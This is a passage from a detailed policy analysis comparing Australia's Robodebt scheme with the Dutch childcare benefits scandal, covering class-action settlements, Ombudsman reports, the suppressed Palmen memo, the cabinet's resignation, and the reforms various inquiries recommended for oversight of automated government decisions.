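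The advice that ended the scheme was much the same as what DSS's lawyer had written in 2014. It had more force because it came from the government's leading barrister while a case was pending, and ignoring it would have meant losing that case in public.

Hanks had suggested such a case in July 2017, more than 18 months before Masterton filed hers. Suing made no sense for most people. The average debt asserted through averaging was about $4,000, far less than a Federal Court case can cost, and a person who loses usually has to pay some of the other side's costs. The tribunal was a cheaper way to get a debt cancelled. People who won there had nothing left to sue over, so the strongest cases tended not to reach court.

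Secrecy must have added to the delay. Lawyers considering a test case had access to an Ombudsman's report that ministers presented as an endorsement, but not to the unpublished rulings in the case's favour or the 2014 and 2018 advice. The lack of a lawsuit even reassured the government. Musolino told the NACC that she had expected a challenge after Hanks's lecture, and that when none came she remained confident in the scheme until 2019.

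### The class actions

The law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, on the day of Robert's announcement. The scheme closed altogether on 30 June 2020. That year the government settled the class action and reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

When the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021, the judge called Robodebt a "shameful chapter" and a "massive failure of public administration". The $112 million in compensation was mainly for the time people had gone without their money. An equal split among the 381,000 people who had paid debts based on averaging would have given each less than $300.

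The Royal Commission's evidence gave the class a reason to reopen the case. Their lawyers argued that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, a more serious accusation than they could support in 2020. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to $475 million more, or about $1,250 per class member by the same rough calculation.

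## The Netherlands, 2017 to 2021: correct warnings that were not acted on

In August 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published a report on CAF 11, the case in which the tax office had stopped childcare benefit for every client of one childminding agency. He concluded that the tax office had ignored the procedure required by law, and told it to apologise to the parents and compensate them. The government took more than two years to agree to do so properly.

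### The Ombudsman's report on 232 families

The investigation began with a complaint from Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of the parents. In February 2016 she told the Ombudsman that the tax office had still not decided seven objections from three of her clients. He referred her to the tax office's own complaints department, and did so again when she came back in March. Ombudsmen commonly expect people to complain to the agency first, but here that delayed the parents' case by months, and the Ombudsman did not open his investigation until November.

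In *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), his investigators van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017) compared what the tax office had done with what the law required. They used the childminding agency's figure of 232 families, which the tax office could neither confirm nor deny. Later counts were closer to 300.

The law required the tax office to ask a parent for evidence, then send a reminder with a new deadline, then suspend payment if it had a concrete reason for suspicion, and to end the benefit only once it had established that the parent did not qualify. In CAF 11 it started with the last step. It recorded the benefit as ended in its computer system on 9 July 2014 and asked for documents about two weeks later, skipping the reminder and the suspension. It told the investigators that it had wanted to prevent parents from fabricating evidence, but they were not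 convinced, since a parent could forge a document at any stage.

The stop also cost parents the benefit they had already received that year. Once payments ended in September, most could no longer afford childcare, so they had no proof of payment for the last four months. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the tax office then reclaimed the benefit for January to August as well. Applying again from 1 September would have protected the rest of the year, but the computer rejected that date because the old claim ended on it. According to the tax office, an application from 2 September would have worked. It deliberately kept this from the parents because it doubted their existing claims, and it told staff to promise them nothing.

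The parents filed 390 objections. By November 2016 the tax office had missed the legal deadline in 160 of them, by an average of eighteen months. It had decided 344 and upheld 51% of those, even under the strict rules of the time, so the original decisions were very unreliable.

Van Zutphen's report covered only one agency, and he accepted the rule that parents must have paid the full costs. He asked the tax office to reassess rejected objections only where parents had supplied all the necessary documents, which was difficult for those whom nobody had told what was missing. But he warned in his foreword that the problem went beyond one agency. In December 2016 he had reported on 3,745 families who waited three to six months for another child benefit, and he found it worrying that his conclusions in both reports were largely the same.

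Van Zutphen had an advantage over Richard Glenn, his Australian counterpart, because he could rely on a public ruling. On 8 March 2017, the Council of State ruled that the tax office had broken the rules on suspension in the case of a CAF 11 parent. Terry Carney first ruled against averaging on the same day, but his decision was not public. Unlike Glenn, van Zutphen reached a conclusion on the law and published it, but he had no power to order compensation, just as Glenn had no power to order DHS to stop averaging.

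### "We should not be too humble"

The tax office (Belastingdienst) replied in November 2017 with *Uw rapport “Geen powerplay maar fair play”*, in which its director general, Jaap Uijlenbroek, accepted that it had concentrated too much on preventing abuse. He wrote that in July 2016 it had ended its practice of stopping benefits during an investigation. This change was an improvement and met the Ombudsman's first recommendation.

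Uijlenbroek offered much less on compensation. The tax office would reassess each case, give parents more time to pay their childcare costs if the delay was not their fault, and be more generous with payment plans. Anyone who had suffered damage could file a claim under the normal rules. He added that about half of the parents were still found to have no right to the benefit after reassessment. This made the original suspicion look better founded than it was, because the reassessment still required parents to meet every condition, and the figure therefore reflected the strictness of the law as well as any abuse.

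The tax office was also cautious about apologising. The Ministerie van Financiën's internal note *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017) dealt with the legal consequences of an apology. Eric Wiebes, the state secretary for finance, wrote that he did not object to apologising but that "we should not be too humble". His successor, Menno Snel, who took office in October 2017, agreed to apologise only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the benefit.

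Wiebes, Snel and Uijlenbroek all told the House of Representatives inquiry that they had seen CAF 11 as an isolated case whose cause the tax office had already removed. They could reasonably expect no new cases, since the practice had ended in 2016, but the tax office had used it on other groups before then, and none of the three asked how many. Van Zutphen's foreword should have led them to ask. Wiebes said he ought to have gone to see the Ombudsman, who would probably have suggested talking to a few of the parents.

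The Ombudsman's staff met officials in January 2018. The Belastingdienst's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018) records that he was still asking about the apologies and the number of objections that April. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, he again asked Snel for a solution for all the CAF 11 families after another court ruling in favour of one of them. He had little means of putting pressure on the ministry other than asking again in public.

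In October 2018 Snel apologised to the parents and to the House, and awarded damages for the slow handling of objections. Parents received €500 for each six months beyond two years that the tax office had taken to decide an objection. This excluded many of the people the Ombudsman had written about. The tax office legally had at most eighteen weeks to decide unless the parent agreed to an extension, so a parent whose objection was delayed by the average eighteen months had waited about 22 months and received nothing. Snel testified that his lawyers had told him €500 was the maximum, and that he had not asked them to look for another way.

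The ministry responsible for childcare policy did even less with the report. Tamara van Ark, who became state secretary for social affairs in October 2017, did not know what was in it. In March 2018, as part of a plan to improve the benefit system, the tax office proposed replacing the all-or-nothing rule with proportional repayments. Van Ark told the House in July that she would look into the idea, but by December nobody had started. Officials were concentrating on the much larger group of parents whose advances had simply been too high.

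### The Palmen memo

The Benefits department's management had received similar advice five months before the Ombudsman's report. It came from Sandra Palmen, who had joined the department in September 2016 as its first coordinator of legal and technical quality. Soon after the Ombudsman announced his investigation, a manager asked her to examine CAF 11. She wrote her advice on 10 March 2017, two days after the Council of State's ruling.

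Palmen advised the managers to uphold the parents' complaint and offer compensation through a settlement. She wrote that the department had acted "laakbaar", or reprehensibly, and asked how it could have stopped the benefits of 300 people on the wrong legal basis and left objections untouched for two years. She predicted that the Ombudsman would be very critical, and warned that the matter would reach the state secretary if the managers did not accept his recommendations.

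She believed that the case against the childminding agency had been strong and that the department had spoiled it through its own mistakes, but a review in 2019 found that the investigation of the agency had also been unsound. Her advice on the parents did not depend on that belief.

The accounting firm PwC later traced the memo for the Ministry of Finance by searching the data of 53 people and interviewing 38. According to PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het ‘memo-Palmen’* (2021), one manager who read it on 13 March wrote that this would be an exceptionally big issue. He suggested changing the sentence in which Palmen had written that she would have advised against the appeal the department had just lost. In the new version, the department "could/should" have made a different choice.

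The managers discussed the memo briefly at an away day the next day. They set up a group to talk to González Pérez but rejected the settlement Palmen had recommended, partly out of a legitimate concern that parents who settled would give up their right to appeal. Instead, the department offered another round of individual assessments, for which parents had to produce their documents again. González Pérez broke off the talks in June and took the case to Pieter Omtzigt, an MP.

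Gerard Blankestijn, who ran the department, did not mention the memo when he briefed Wiebes and Snel on the Ombudsman's report. He told the House of Representatives inquiry that the memo was only a recommendation to the managers, and that they were covering all of Palmen's points by following the Ombudsman. In fact, they left out compensation, which both Palmen and the Ombudsman had recommended. Palmen left in May 2017, partly because she disagreed with the managers about her position in the organisation.

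Nobody filed the memo with the management team's papers. It had no date, author or addressee, which made it harder to find, but several people later had it and did not pass it on.

| Search or request | What happened to the memo |
|---|---|
| Tax office's computer auditors, autumn 2018 | They searched the names of files and folders, not the contents, and missed it |
| Fact sheets for Snel, June 2019 | Officials referred to it in the first set and left it out of later ones |
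| Freedom of information request by RTL Nieuws, July 2019 | The ministry considered it outside the request, which asked for papers sent to the state secretary |
| Donner committee, 2019–20 | The ministry did not supply it |
| Government's internal audit service, March 2020 | The auditors received it days before publishing and did not mention it in their report |
| House of Representatives inquiry, August 2020 | Palmen sent it in herself, but an official held it back because it had not reached the top of the tax office |

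Some of these decisions are defensible individually. The Donner committee, for example, had said that the ministry should not volunteer documents. Others are harder to explain. On 5 June 2019 an official asked a colleague not to circulate the memo or save it in the ministry's document system. The official later said this was to keep the reconstruction of the memo's path clean. Neither PwC nor the parliamentary inquiry could establish why the reference was missing from the fact sheets two days later. PwC found no sign that Snel, his minister or Uijlenbroek had received the memo itself, but Snel had received the first fact sheets.

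The ministry had archived that first set, and MPs eventually found the reference in it. Omtzigt asked for the memo on 15 October 2020. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2020), by then Alexandra van Huffelen, sent it five days later with Palmen's most important passages blacked out as "personal policy views", although her covering letter summarised much of the advice. She released the full text on 4 December, after the passages had been revealed at a public hearing.

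In a later answer recorded by the House of Representatives, the government agreed that following Palmen's advice would have prevented much suffering. Ministers might not have followed it even if they had seen it. The Ombudsman gave them much the same advice in August 2017, and they did not act on his call for compensation. The memo would have mattered more to parliament, as evidence that the department's own expert had called its conduct reprehensible.

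Palmen later became state secretary for the compensation of parents. In September 2025, officials warned internally that parents were not receiving all the relevant documents about their cases, but her ministry said the warning never reached her (de Kruif, *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*).

### How MPs and journalists obtained the facts

Omtzigt was a Christian Democrat, and from October 2017 his party was in the government he was questioning. Renske Leijten, who pursued the matter with him, belonged to the opposition Socialist Party. Both depended on answers drafted by the organisation they were asking about.

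In one of his first questions, Omtzigt asked whether the sudden stops of 2014 had done unnecessary and serious harm to any parents. On 15 September 2017, five weeks after the Ombudsman had described such harm, Wiebes replied, "There is no evidence of that." Elsewhere in his answers, published by the Tweede Kamer, he conceded that individual parents had experienced "hinder" (inconvenience), but said the method had suited the political climate of 2013 and 2014. He later called his "no evidence" answer incomprehensible, wrong and idiotic.

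Follow-up was also slow. MPs sent written questions about the Ombudsman's report on 6 March 2018 and received answers ten weeks later, according to the Tweede Kamer (2018). Snel did not promise to have the other CAF cases investigated and to meet the parents until a debate on 21 March 2019.

On 28 May 2019 the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws asked the Ministry of Finance when it had received the evidence against the CAF 11 agency. To answer, officials put the events in order and discovered that the ministry had misinformed the House by dating the warnings from municipal health inspectors to 2013, when they were older. In a later debate, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, Omtzigt pointed out that the warnings came from 2011 and that the problems had been solved by 2013, a year before the benefits stopped.

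On 4 June an official who had reviewed the file reported that the investigation did not justify what the tax office had done to the parents. Until then, the ministry had believed that the procedure was careless but that stopping the benefits was correct. Uijlenbroek and Snel now concluded that the parents had been right. In the first set of fact sheets, officials noted that staff had orders to check the parents' documents very critically: "We had to find something." The next set omitted both this quotation and the reference to Palmen's memo.

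The ministry did not examine its own file until outsiders asked questions, nearly two years after the Ombudsman's report. Wopke Hoekstra, the minister of finance, credited the breakthrough to a court ruling, the media and MPs. The House had the right to ask for information all along, but without documents or a source inside the tax office, it could not easily tell that an answer was false.

### Why compensation had to wait again

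Snel met some of the parents on 11 June 2019 and came away more determined to compensate them. His officials had already proposed, in a memorandum of 6 June, an individual settlement with each CAF 11 parent, covering outstanding benefit, interest and legal costs, plus €5,000 in damages. The damages would have come to about €1.5 million for some 300 parents.

The obstacle was the fear of setting a precedent. The State Advocate warned that it would be hard to distinguish these parents from others with similar experiences. Officials at Social Affairs feared claims in other childcare cases and against other benefit agencies, and objected to paying. According to another note from that month, which the State Secretary for Finance later sent to the House, as many as 600,000 applicants might claim more benefit retrospectively.

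The other cases were not all alike. In CAF 16, the tax office had also stopped benefits at once without telling parents which documents were missing, but officials said that many of those parents later turned out to have committed fraud. This was a reason to distinguish between groups, but a weak reason to keep the CAF 11 parents waiting once the ministry had accepted that they were right.

On the State Advocate's advice, Snel waited for an outside committee that he had set up in May under Piet Hein Donner. Donner was a former minister who had been vice-president of the Council of State, in practice its head, until 2018. The vice-president does not run the Council's judicial division, but Donner was an awkward choice to assess the effects of a rule that its judges had upheld. Another of the three members, Jetta Klijnsma, had been a state secretary at Social Affairs until 2017, though not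 the one in charge of childcare.

### The reversal, the Donner committee and the cabinet's resignation

As late as 2018, the Council of State ruled that a parent had no right to benefit because €190 of €17,062 in childcare costs remained unpaid. Snel had not known that the tax office reclaimed a whole year's benefit in such cases. He learned this from a memorandum of 3 May 2019 about the April ruling, in which the judges first made an exception for small shortfalls. His officials advised him to define "small" narrowly, but he told them to find a way to be more flexible.

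On 23 October 2019 the judges abandoned the rule. They held that a parent who had paid part of the costs could be entitled to part of the benefit, and that the tax office had to consider whether full recovery was disproportionate. Parliament had not changed the relevant law in the meantime, so it is hard to maintain that the judges' earlier reading had been unavoidable. In a debate published by the Tweede Kamer, an MP summed up the change by saying that someone who had got €100 wrong would no longer have to repay €10,000.

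The ruling ended the rule for open and future cases. Parents whose cases had already closed depended on the government, and for them the Donner committee mattered more. In its interim report of November 2019, the committee found that the tax office had shown "institutional bias" against the CAF 11 parents and recommended compensation. The cabinet accepted the recommendation. González Pérez testified that the tax office did not carry out the Council of State's March 2017 ruling until that December. About forty of her clients still disagreed with what they were offered. Snel resigned the same month. In March 2020, the committee's final report showed that parents in other CAF cases had been treated the same way and that the law itself had been too rigid.

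The parliamentary inquiry published its report in December 2020, and on 15 January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned. Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, left office immediately. The other ministers stayed on as caretakers until after the election already due in March, and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister. The resignation was an unusually strong acknowledgement of responsibility, but it came after the tax office had abandoned both the practice of stopping benefits for whole groups, in 2016, and the all-or-nothing rule, in 2019.

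### The privacy regulator

González Pérez had wanted to discuss nationality with the tax office in the spring of 2017. From 2013, the CAF team's standard request for data on an agency's clients included their first and second nationalities, according to PwC. In June 2019 Snel told the House that nationality had not been a criterion for starting a CAF case and that the tax office had recently removed it from the request.

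On 17 July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that the tax office had kept data on the second nationality of Dutch citizens that it should have deleted in 2014. In 2018 its systems still contained such data on about 1.4 million people. The tax office had also used applicants' nationality as an indicator in its risk-scoring model and in its search for organised fraud, and the Authority judged both uses discriminatory. Snel's answer had been about how cases began, so it left out much of this.

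The Authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for these violations in December 2021. In April 2022 it imposed a separate fine of €3.7 million for a blacklist of people the tax office suspected of fraud. Both fines came more than seven years after the CAF 11 parents lost their benefit. They were also a doubtful deterrent, because the Ministry of Finance paid them with public money.

If the Authority had examined the risk model earlier, while the tax office was still using nationality in it, it could have ordered a change without waiting for a parent to sue. But few people outside the tax office could have alerted the Authority, since parents did not know how the model selected them. The Authority would have had to inspect the system on its own initiative.

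### What the auditors examined

The Netherlands Court of Audit had pressed the tax office for years about benefits it should not have paid. No one asked the government's internal audit service whether the tax office had wrongly taken benefits away until March 2019, when Snel asked it to examine the CAF cases since 2013. Snel, Wiebes and Uijlenbroek could have asked for this examination in 2017. The audit service reported a year after Snel's request, on the same day as the Donner committee, and confirmed that the problems extended well beyond CAF 11.

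The State Secretary for Finance told the House that the auditors had included Palmen's memo in their investigation and that it had confirmed their findings. PwC found that the auditors had decided not to use the memo in their report because it added nothing to the answer to their question. Both statements may be accurate, but an MP who read only the first would have expected to find the memo in the report.

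The auditors were judging whether the tax office had treated parents properly, and the memo may have been redundant for that purpose. But it also showed parliament when the managers had first heard that parents had been treated improperly, which nobody had asked the auditors to find out.

### The judges examine themselves

The House of Representatives inquiry called on every state body involved, in its December 2020 report, to work out how to prevent a repetition. The judicial division of the Council of State and the district courts each reviewed their own rulings and published their conclusions in the autumn of 2021.

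The district judges concluded that they had followed the Council's strict line for too long. They had some excuse, since the Council could overturn them on appeal. But a lower court could help a parent. In one CAF 11 case, a district court awarded a parent €7,112 in November 2015 in benefit for January to August 2014. The tax office appealed, and she had to wait until March 2017 for the Council to confirm the award.

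The Council's review included the apology to parents who could prove part of their costs. Its judges could have changed their approach without waiting for a minister, a budget or a new law, and they did so eleven years after their first strict rulings.

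## What the inquiries of 2020 to 2024 found and recommended

The Dutch courts examined their own rulings because a parliamentary inquiry had told every state body involved to work out how to prevent a repeat. Three more inquiries into the Dutch scandal and Robodebt had reported by early 2024. All of them tried to explain why the checks had failed. Some of their disagreements arose because they had different powers and looked at different institutions.

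### Mandates, powers and evidence

| Inquiry | Who conducted it | What it examined | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Dutch inquiry | A committee of MPs | What had happened with childcare benefit | Documents, and ministers and officials under oath |
| Venice Commission opinion, October 2021 | Four members, from Ireland, France, Norway and Croatia | Which laws and practices had weakened the checks, and how to repair them | Existing reports and two days of online meetings |
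| Robodebt Royal Commission, July 2023 | Catherine Holmes, a former judge | How and why the government set up Robodebt, how it handled complaints and challenges, and what the scheme cost | 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents |
| 2024 Dutch inquiry | A committee of MPs | How the government fought benefit fraud in general, and the effects on citizens | Documents, private interviews and 40 public hearings |

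Holmes sent 380 notices demanding information or documents and held 303 hours of hearings, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. But she had so little direct evidence of many events that she relied heavily on emails and briefing papers.

The Venice Commission had no power to compel anyone. It acknowledged that it could not investigate the facts or establish causes, and it took most of its account of events from an English translation of the 2020 report. That account therefore does not independently confirm the report, although the Commission's legal analysis is independent of it.

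The 2020 inquiry covered only childcare benefit. Two weeks before it reported, the government told the House that it would also compensate people it had treated wrongly over other benefits, including housing and healthcare benefits. Witnesses had said at the hearings that there was no sign of errors in those benefits. The 2024 inquiry had a wider mandate that included the House's own role and the risk profiles that the 2020 committee could not examine. Five of its eight members left after the November 2023 election, but all eight had helped draft the conclusions and recommendations.

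### Whom the inquiries blamed

Both Dutch inquiries blamed all three branches of the state. In a passage that the Venice Commission quotes, the 2020 committee accused the tax office, the legislature and the courts of breaching basic principles of the rule of law. It said the administrative courts had upheld decisions that applied the law more harshly than it required.

The 2024 Dutch inquiry extended this criticism to social security in general. It concluded that parliament had passed poor laws, agencies had acted unlawfully, and judges had known of the devastating results and ignored them. It also held MPs partly responsible for the suffering, because they and journalists had pushed for tough action on fraud.

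Good evidence supports the charge against MPs. After the Bulgarian fraud of 2013, the government proposed a law to tighten checks and penalties. The Council of State warned that the law would weaken people's access to justice and that parliament might be moving too fast to examine it properly. The state secretary for finance warned that innocent people could suffer. Bouwmeester writes that most MPs still wanted even stricter rules, and that both chambers passed the law unanimously within six months of their debate on the fraud.

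In her preface, Holmes named four watchdogs that had not hindered Robodebt: the Ombudsman, the Office of Legal Services Coordination, the privacy regulator and the tribunal. According to the Attorney-General's Department, she found this as disheartening as the "dishonesty and collusion" that had hidden the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

The inquiries' accounts differ partly because the events differed. Australian tribunal members ruled against averaging and officials kept the rulings quiet, whereas the highest Dutch court publicly approved the all-or-nothing rule. The accounts also differ because the inquiries had different mandates. Dutch MPs could investigate their own chamber, while parliamentary privilege restricted what Holmes could write about the Australian parliament's work.

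Holmes's list is a little unfair to the tribunal, whose members did identify the legal defect. Terry Carney, one of those members, described a "complete breakdown of all the accountability checks and balances" in an interview for the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023). He said that only 0.05% of the unlawful debts, or one in 2,000, reached the tribunal. Even perfect decisions in those cases would have left the rest of the debts in place.

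The Venice Commission was less critical, calling the Netherlands "a well-functioning state" whose checks had eventually worked, though far too late. It attributed parliament's weakness largely to coalition politics. Because the House had 19 parties and governments had narrow majorities, governing parties discouraged their MPs from criticising ministers, though Pieter Omtzigt did so anyway.

Coalition politics cannot be the whole explanation, because the Venice Commission described a similar failure in Norway. For years, the Norwegian welfare agency wrongly forbade people on certain benefits to travel to other European countries. Prosecutors and judges, including those on the Supreme Court, largely accepted the agency's reading of the law. Bouwmeester reports at least 2,400 wrongful repayment demands and 80 wrongful fraud convictions.

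The Venice Commission was confident that Dutch reforms would prevent a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal. The 2024 inquiry, which had far more evidence and reported more than two years later, warned that it "could happen again tomorrow".

### Getting answers to the Ombudsman

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made 57 recommendations. The Australian Government counts 56, apparently because the last one, about cabinet secrecy, has no number. Recommendations 21.1 to 21.5 concern the Ombudsman.

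Holmes recommended a law requiring department heads to ensure that their departments use their "best endeavours" to help an Ombudsman's investigation, with a matching duty on staff (recommendation 21.1). The Ombudsman's office had assumed in 2017 that officials would answer in good faith, but the Royal Commission said that some showed a "readiness to conceal and mislead" (quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) later supported that view with its finding against Serena Wilson.

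An official determined to mislead an investigator will probably do so despite the new duty, since the public service code of conduct already required honesty. The duty may be more help to an official like Anne Pulford, the DSS lawyer who wanted to send the Ombudsman both pieces of legal advice. It would have let her tell her superiors that withholding one would break the law.

Holmes also recommended giving the Ombudsman a power equivalent to the one in section 33(3) of the Auditor-General Act, which obliges agencies to give auditors reasonable facilities when they inspect records (21.2). In 2017, by contrast, the Ombudsman's staff had accepted DHS's offer to hand over whatever legal advice DHS thought useful. In *Inquiry into Oversight Legislation Amendment Bill 2024*, Iain Anderson, a later Ombudsman, supported a bill to introduce both changes (Anderson, 2024).

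Under Recommendation 21.3, a department's lawyers would oversee its replies to an own motion investigation. At DSS, policy officials had controlled the replies and a deputy secretary had approved them. Putting lawyers in charge helps only if they are independent, and Holmes thought the lawyers at both departments had not been. She therefore also recommended training in professional independence, and a place for the Australian Government Solicitor on the panels that choose each department's chief lawyer.

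Holmes asked the Ombudsman to log its communications with any department it investigates (21.4), so that it would be easier to establish what officials had said at meetings such as the one of 16 January 2017. She made a similar recommendation for the Office of Legal Services Coordination, where nobody had recorded the phone call in which DHS's chief lawyer supposedly reported no legal issues. The official who remembered making the call agreed that a confirming email would have taken two minutes.

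The last of the five recommendations (21.5) was to keep the Ombudsman's powers to refer questions to the tribunal, or to recommend that an agency do so, after a new body replaced the tribunal. Richard Glenn had these powers in 2017 and did not use them.

None of these changes would have required Glenn to publish his doubts. Holmes could have recommended requiring an Ombudsman who has serious doubts about a scheme's legality and cannot resolve them to publish them or refer the question to someone who can resolve it.

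### Legal advice for ministers

Robodebt went to cabinet with a checklist that listed it as needing no legislation. Four recommendations would make such a statement harder to misunderstand. Every budget proposal would have to state whether carrying it out lawfully requires a change in the law, separately from whether the spending needs a law to authorise it (15.1). Officials would attach any legal advice on that question (15.2) and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor had reviewed the advice and agreed with it (15.3). The checklist would show who had advised on which legal risk (15.4).

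According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of Holmes's reasoning, if DSS had had to attach its 2014 advice, other departments might have asked what had changed since. DSS and DHS would then have had to explain, and it might have become obvious that nothing important had. DSS did not usually share advice unless somebody asked, because it wanted to protect legal privilege, the right to keep a lawyer's advice confidential. Holmes doubted that this reason was sound. The privilege belongs to the government as a whole, so one department can show advice to another without losing the privilege.

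These recommendations have two weaknesses. A department that has not asked for legal advice has nothing to attach, and DHS had not asked its lawyers about averaging. DSS did have advice, but Mark Withnell had told DSS officials that DHS would not use averaging to calculate debts, so they could honestly have concluded that the advice no longer applied and left it out. The rule would be stronger if officials also had to attach advice on earlier versions of a proposal and explain how the new version differed.

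Two further recommendations, 19.5 for DSS and 19.6 for Services Australia, would give officials three months to have draft legal advice finalised or record why they did not need a final version. DSS received the Clayton Utz draft on 14 August 2018, so it would have had to act by mid-November, a year before the government stopped relying on averaging. It could still have abandoned the draft, but someone would have had to record why the department did not want a final version of advice that many of its debts were unlawful.

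Holmes also recommended clearer rules on when departments must share legal advice. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* called the need for this recommendation baffling. It described not sharing advice as one of the departments' most significant failures, because this left the Attorney-General and the Office of Legal Services Coordination unaware of the dispute for much of the scheme's life.

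Holmes proposed simpler rules and better guidance for the Office of Legal Services Coordination, and enough staff and money to do its job. She did not propose giving it the power to compel a department to report a legal problem, so a department could probably still deny having one, as DHS apparently did in 2017.

### Making tribunal rulings count

DHS had no system for noticing that tribunal members were repeatedly rejecting the same method. Its procedures with DSS dealt with each ruling separately, mainly to decide whether to appeal. Holmes recommended that Services Australia identify rulings that raise important legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials in both departments (20.1). DSS would keep its own system for alerting its secretary, who heads the department (20.3). Lawyers who advise on appeals would receive training on their duties to the tribunal (20.2).

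Together, these steps would make it much harder for senior officials to say they had not known. But they might not change what officials do, since DHS's appeals branch and chief lawyer already knew in 2017 that the department was losing such cases.

Publishing the tribunal's rulings would have been a greater threat to the scheme. Holmes recommended that the new tribunal publish first-level social security decisions containing important conclusions of law or implications for policy (recommendation 20.4). If the old tribunal had done this in 2017, people with debts based on income averaging, journalists and senators could have cited Carney's ruling of March that year.

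The Dutch case suggests that publishing rulings may not be enough to draw scrutiny. The Council of State's strict rulings were public, yet no legal scholar criticised them in print before 2018. Carney's ruling, however, contradicted the government, so it would have been news if published.

Holmes also recommended reviving the Administrative Review Council, a former advisory body on the system for reviewing official decisions, or creating something similar (20.5). In 2004 the council had published principles for automated decisions, which Glenn cited in his report on Robodebt. A revived council could look for problems across departments and train officials in administrative law. But the 2004 principles had not stopped DHS, and Holmes did not suggest giving the council power to order departments to follow them.

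### Rules and an auditor for automated decisions

Australia had authorised automated decisions one law at a time, without common standards for which decisions to automate or how people could challenge them. Holmes regarded this as a stopgap and asked the government to consider a single legal framework (recommendation 17.1). Under it, agencies would explain in plain language that they use automation and how it works, give people a clear way to challenge a decision, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

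Access to the rules would have been especially useful in Robodebt. An expert who knew that DHS divided a year's income by 26 could have shown in a few minutes how that creates a false debt.

Holmes also asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions (17.2). The body would examine their technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use, but legality is not listed. An auditor who checked only whether DHS's software averaged income as designed would have found that it did. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to compare averaged debts with payslips or ask a lawyer whether an average could prove a debt.

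iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as "extremely rigid", since the software went on applying its rules until somebody changed them. The Royal Commission expected more sophisticated automation and AI to be capable of worse, because of the "speed and scale" at which agencies can introduce them and the difficulty of tracing what went wrong.

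### The Dutch proposals

The 2024 Dutch inquiry recommended moving the judicial division of the Council of State into the ordinary judiciary. The Venice Commission had reported that by 2021 only two people still served both as judges and as advisers on legislation, and it suggested that the Netherlands could complete the separation.

Separating the judges from the Council's advisers would make the judges look more independent, but the Council's double role probably did not cause the strict rulings, because its own advisers had warned that the law was too harsh. Bouwmeester reports a broader criticism, that Dutch administrative judges had become too deferential to parliament and too close to the government. Moving them to another institution would not by itself change that, and the Venice Commission thought that only the judges could change their own culture.

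It also suggested regular contact between the district courts and the Council of State, and a way for judges to warn parliament that a law was causing widespread problems. These modest proposals address what went wrong. The Council's judges said they had seen the cases one at a time, and a district judge who thought the rule too harsh could say so only in a ruling, which the Council might overturn.

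The Venice Commission proposed that the Dutch parliament consider including a hardship or proportionality clause in future laws where appropriate. It preferred clauses tailored to each law, because a very general clause could lead to a very large number of court cases and leave judges to make policy. It also suggested writing a review date into new laws, so that officials would have to check for any hardship that advisers had predicted.

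Scholars disagree about whether the childcare law lacked such a safeguard. Bouwmeester writes that some blamed a draconian law, while others argued that officials and judges could have acted proportionately all along. The judges changed their position in October 2019 under the same law, which supports the second view. A clause would still have helped parents, because officials and judges could no longer have cited its absence to justify refusing them.

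Article 120 of the Dutch constitution forbids courts to decide whether an act of parliament is constitutional. No other member of the Council of Europe has such a complete ban. The 2024 Dutch inquiry recommended testing laws against the constitution before and after parliament passes them.

The Venice Commission was not sure, with good reason, that constitutional review would have prevented the Dutch scandal. Dutch judges could already refuse to apply a law that conflicted with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council of State's judges had weighed proportionality under the Convention in other disputes about means-tested benefits, but in the childcare cases they held that the relevant right did not apply. They might have read a constitutional right just as narrowly. Norway allows some constitutional review and had its own benefits scandal, although the mistake there concerned European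 law.

The 2024 Dutch inquiry recommended higher fees for legal-aid lawyers, looser conditions for subsidised help, and a nationwide network for people with legal and social problems. The Venice Commission said that agencies should make it simple to complain and tell people how to do so.

Many parents had no lawyer or lost on a formality, and these proposals respond to both problems. Lawyers could not have won cases in which the Council of State's rule clearly applied, but they might have seen patterns sooner than judges did. Eva González Pérez saw one when many clients of the same childminding agency came to her.

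The 2024 Dutch inquiry recommended a larger budget for the Data Protection Authority and legal accountability for government bodies that discriminate. The Authority did not report on the tax office's use of nationality until 2020. The Venice Commission suggested that agencies keep anonymised copies of the data used to train their models, so that others can later check for bias.

The Venice Commission also cited the EU's rule against decisions based solely on automated processing. That rule fits the Dutch case poorly, because the model selected files and officials then decided what to do about them. Safeguards limited to fully automated decisions would not cover a system like this.

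Thirty of the 150 members of the Dutch House can force a debate, but starting an inquiry or a committee hearing requires a majority. The Venice Commission suggested letting thirty members start those as well, so that governing parties could not block them. It also rejected the ministry's practice of withholding officials' "personal opinions", arguing that the people doing the scrutiny should decide what information they need. The constitution gives MPs a right to information, but the Commission heard that no court can enforce it.

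The 2024 Dutch inquiry proposed abolishing the benefits system, its only proposal that went beyond better checks. This could remove the advances and later recalculations that had exposed parents to large repayments.

### What the inquiries left out

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme named the privacy regulator among the failed checks but recommended no action by it. The commission recommended obtaining legal advice on the data exchanges between Services Australia and the tax office, and said the two agencies should manage those exchanges better. This leaves the organisations that caused the problem mostly responsible for correcting it. Commissioner Holmes had criticised the regulator for preferring voluntary assessments to a formal investigation, and could have recommended when it should move from assessments to an investigation.

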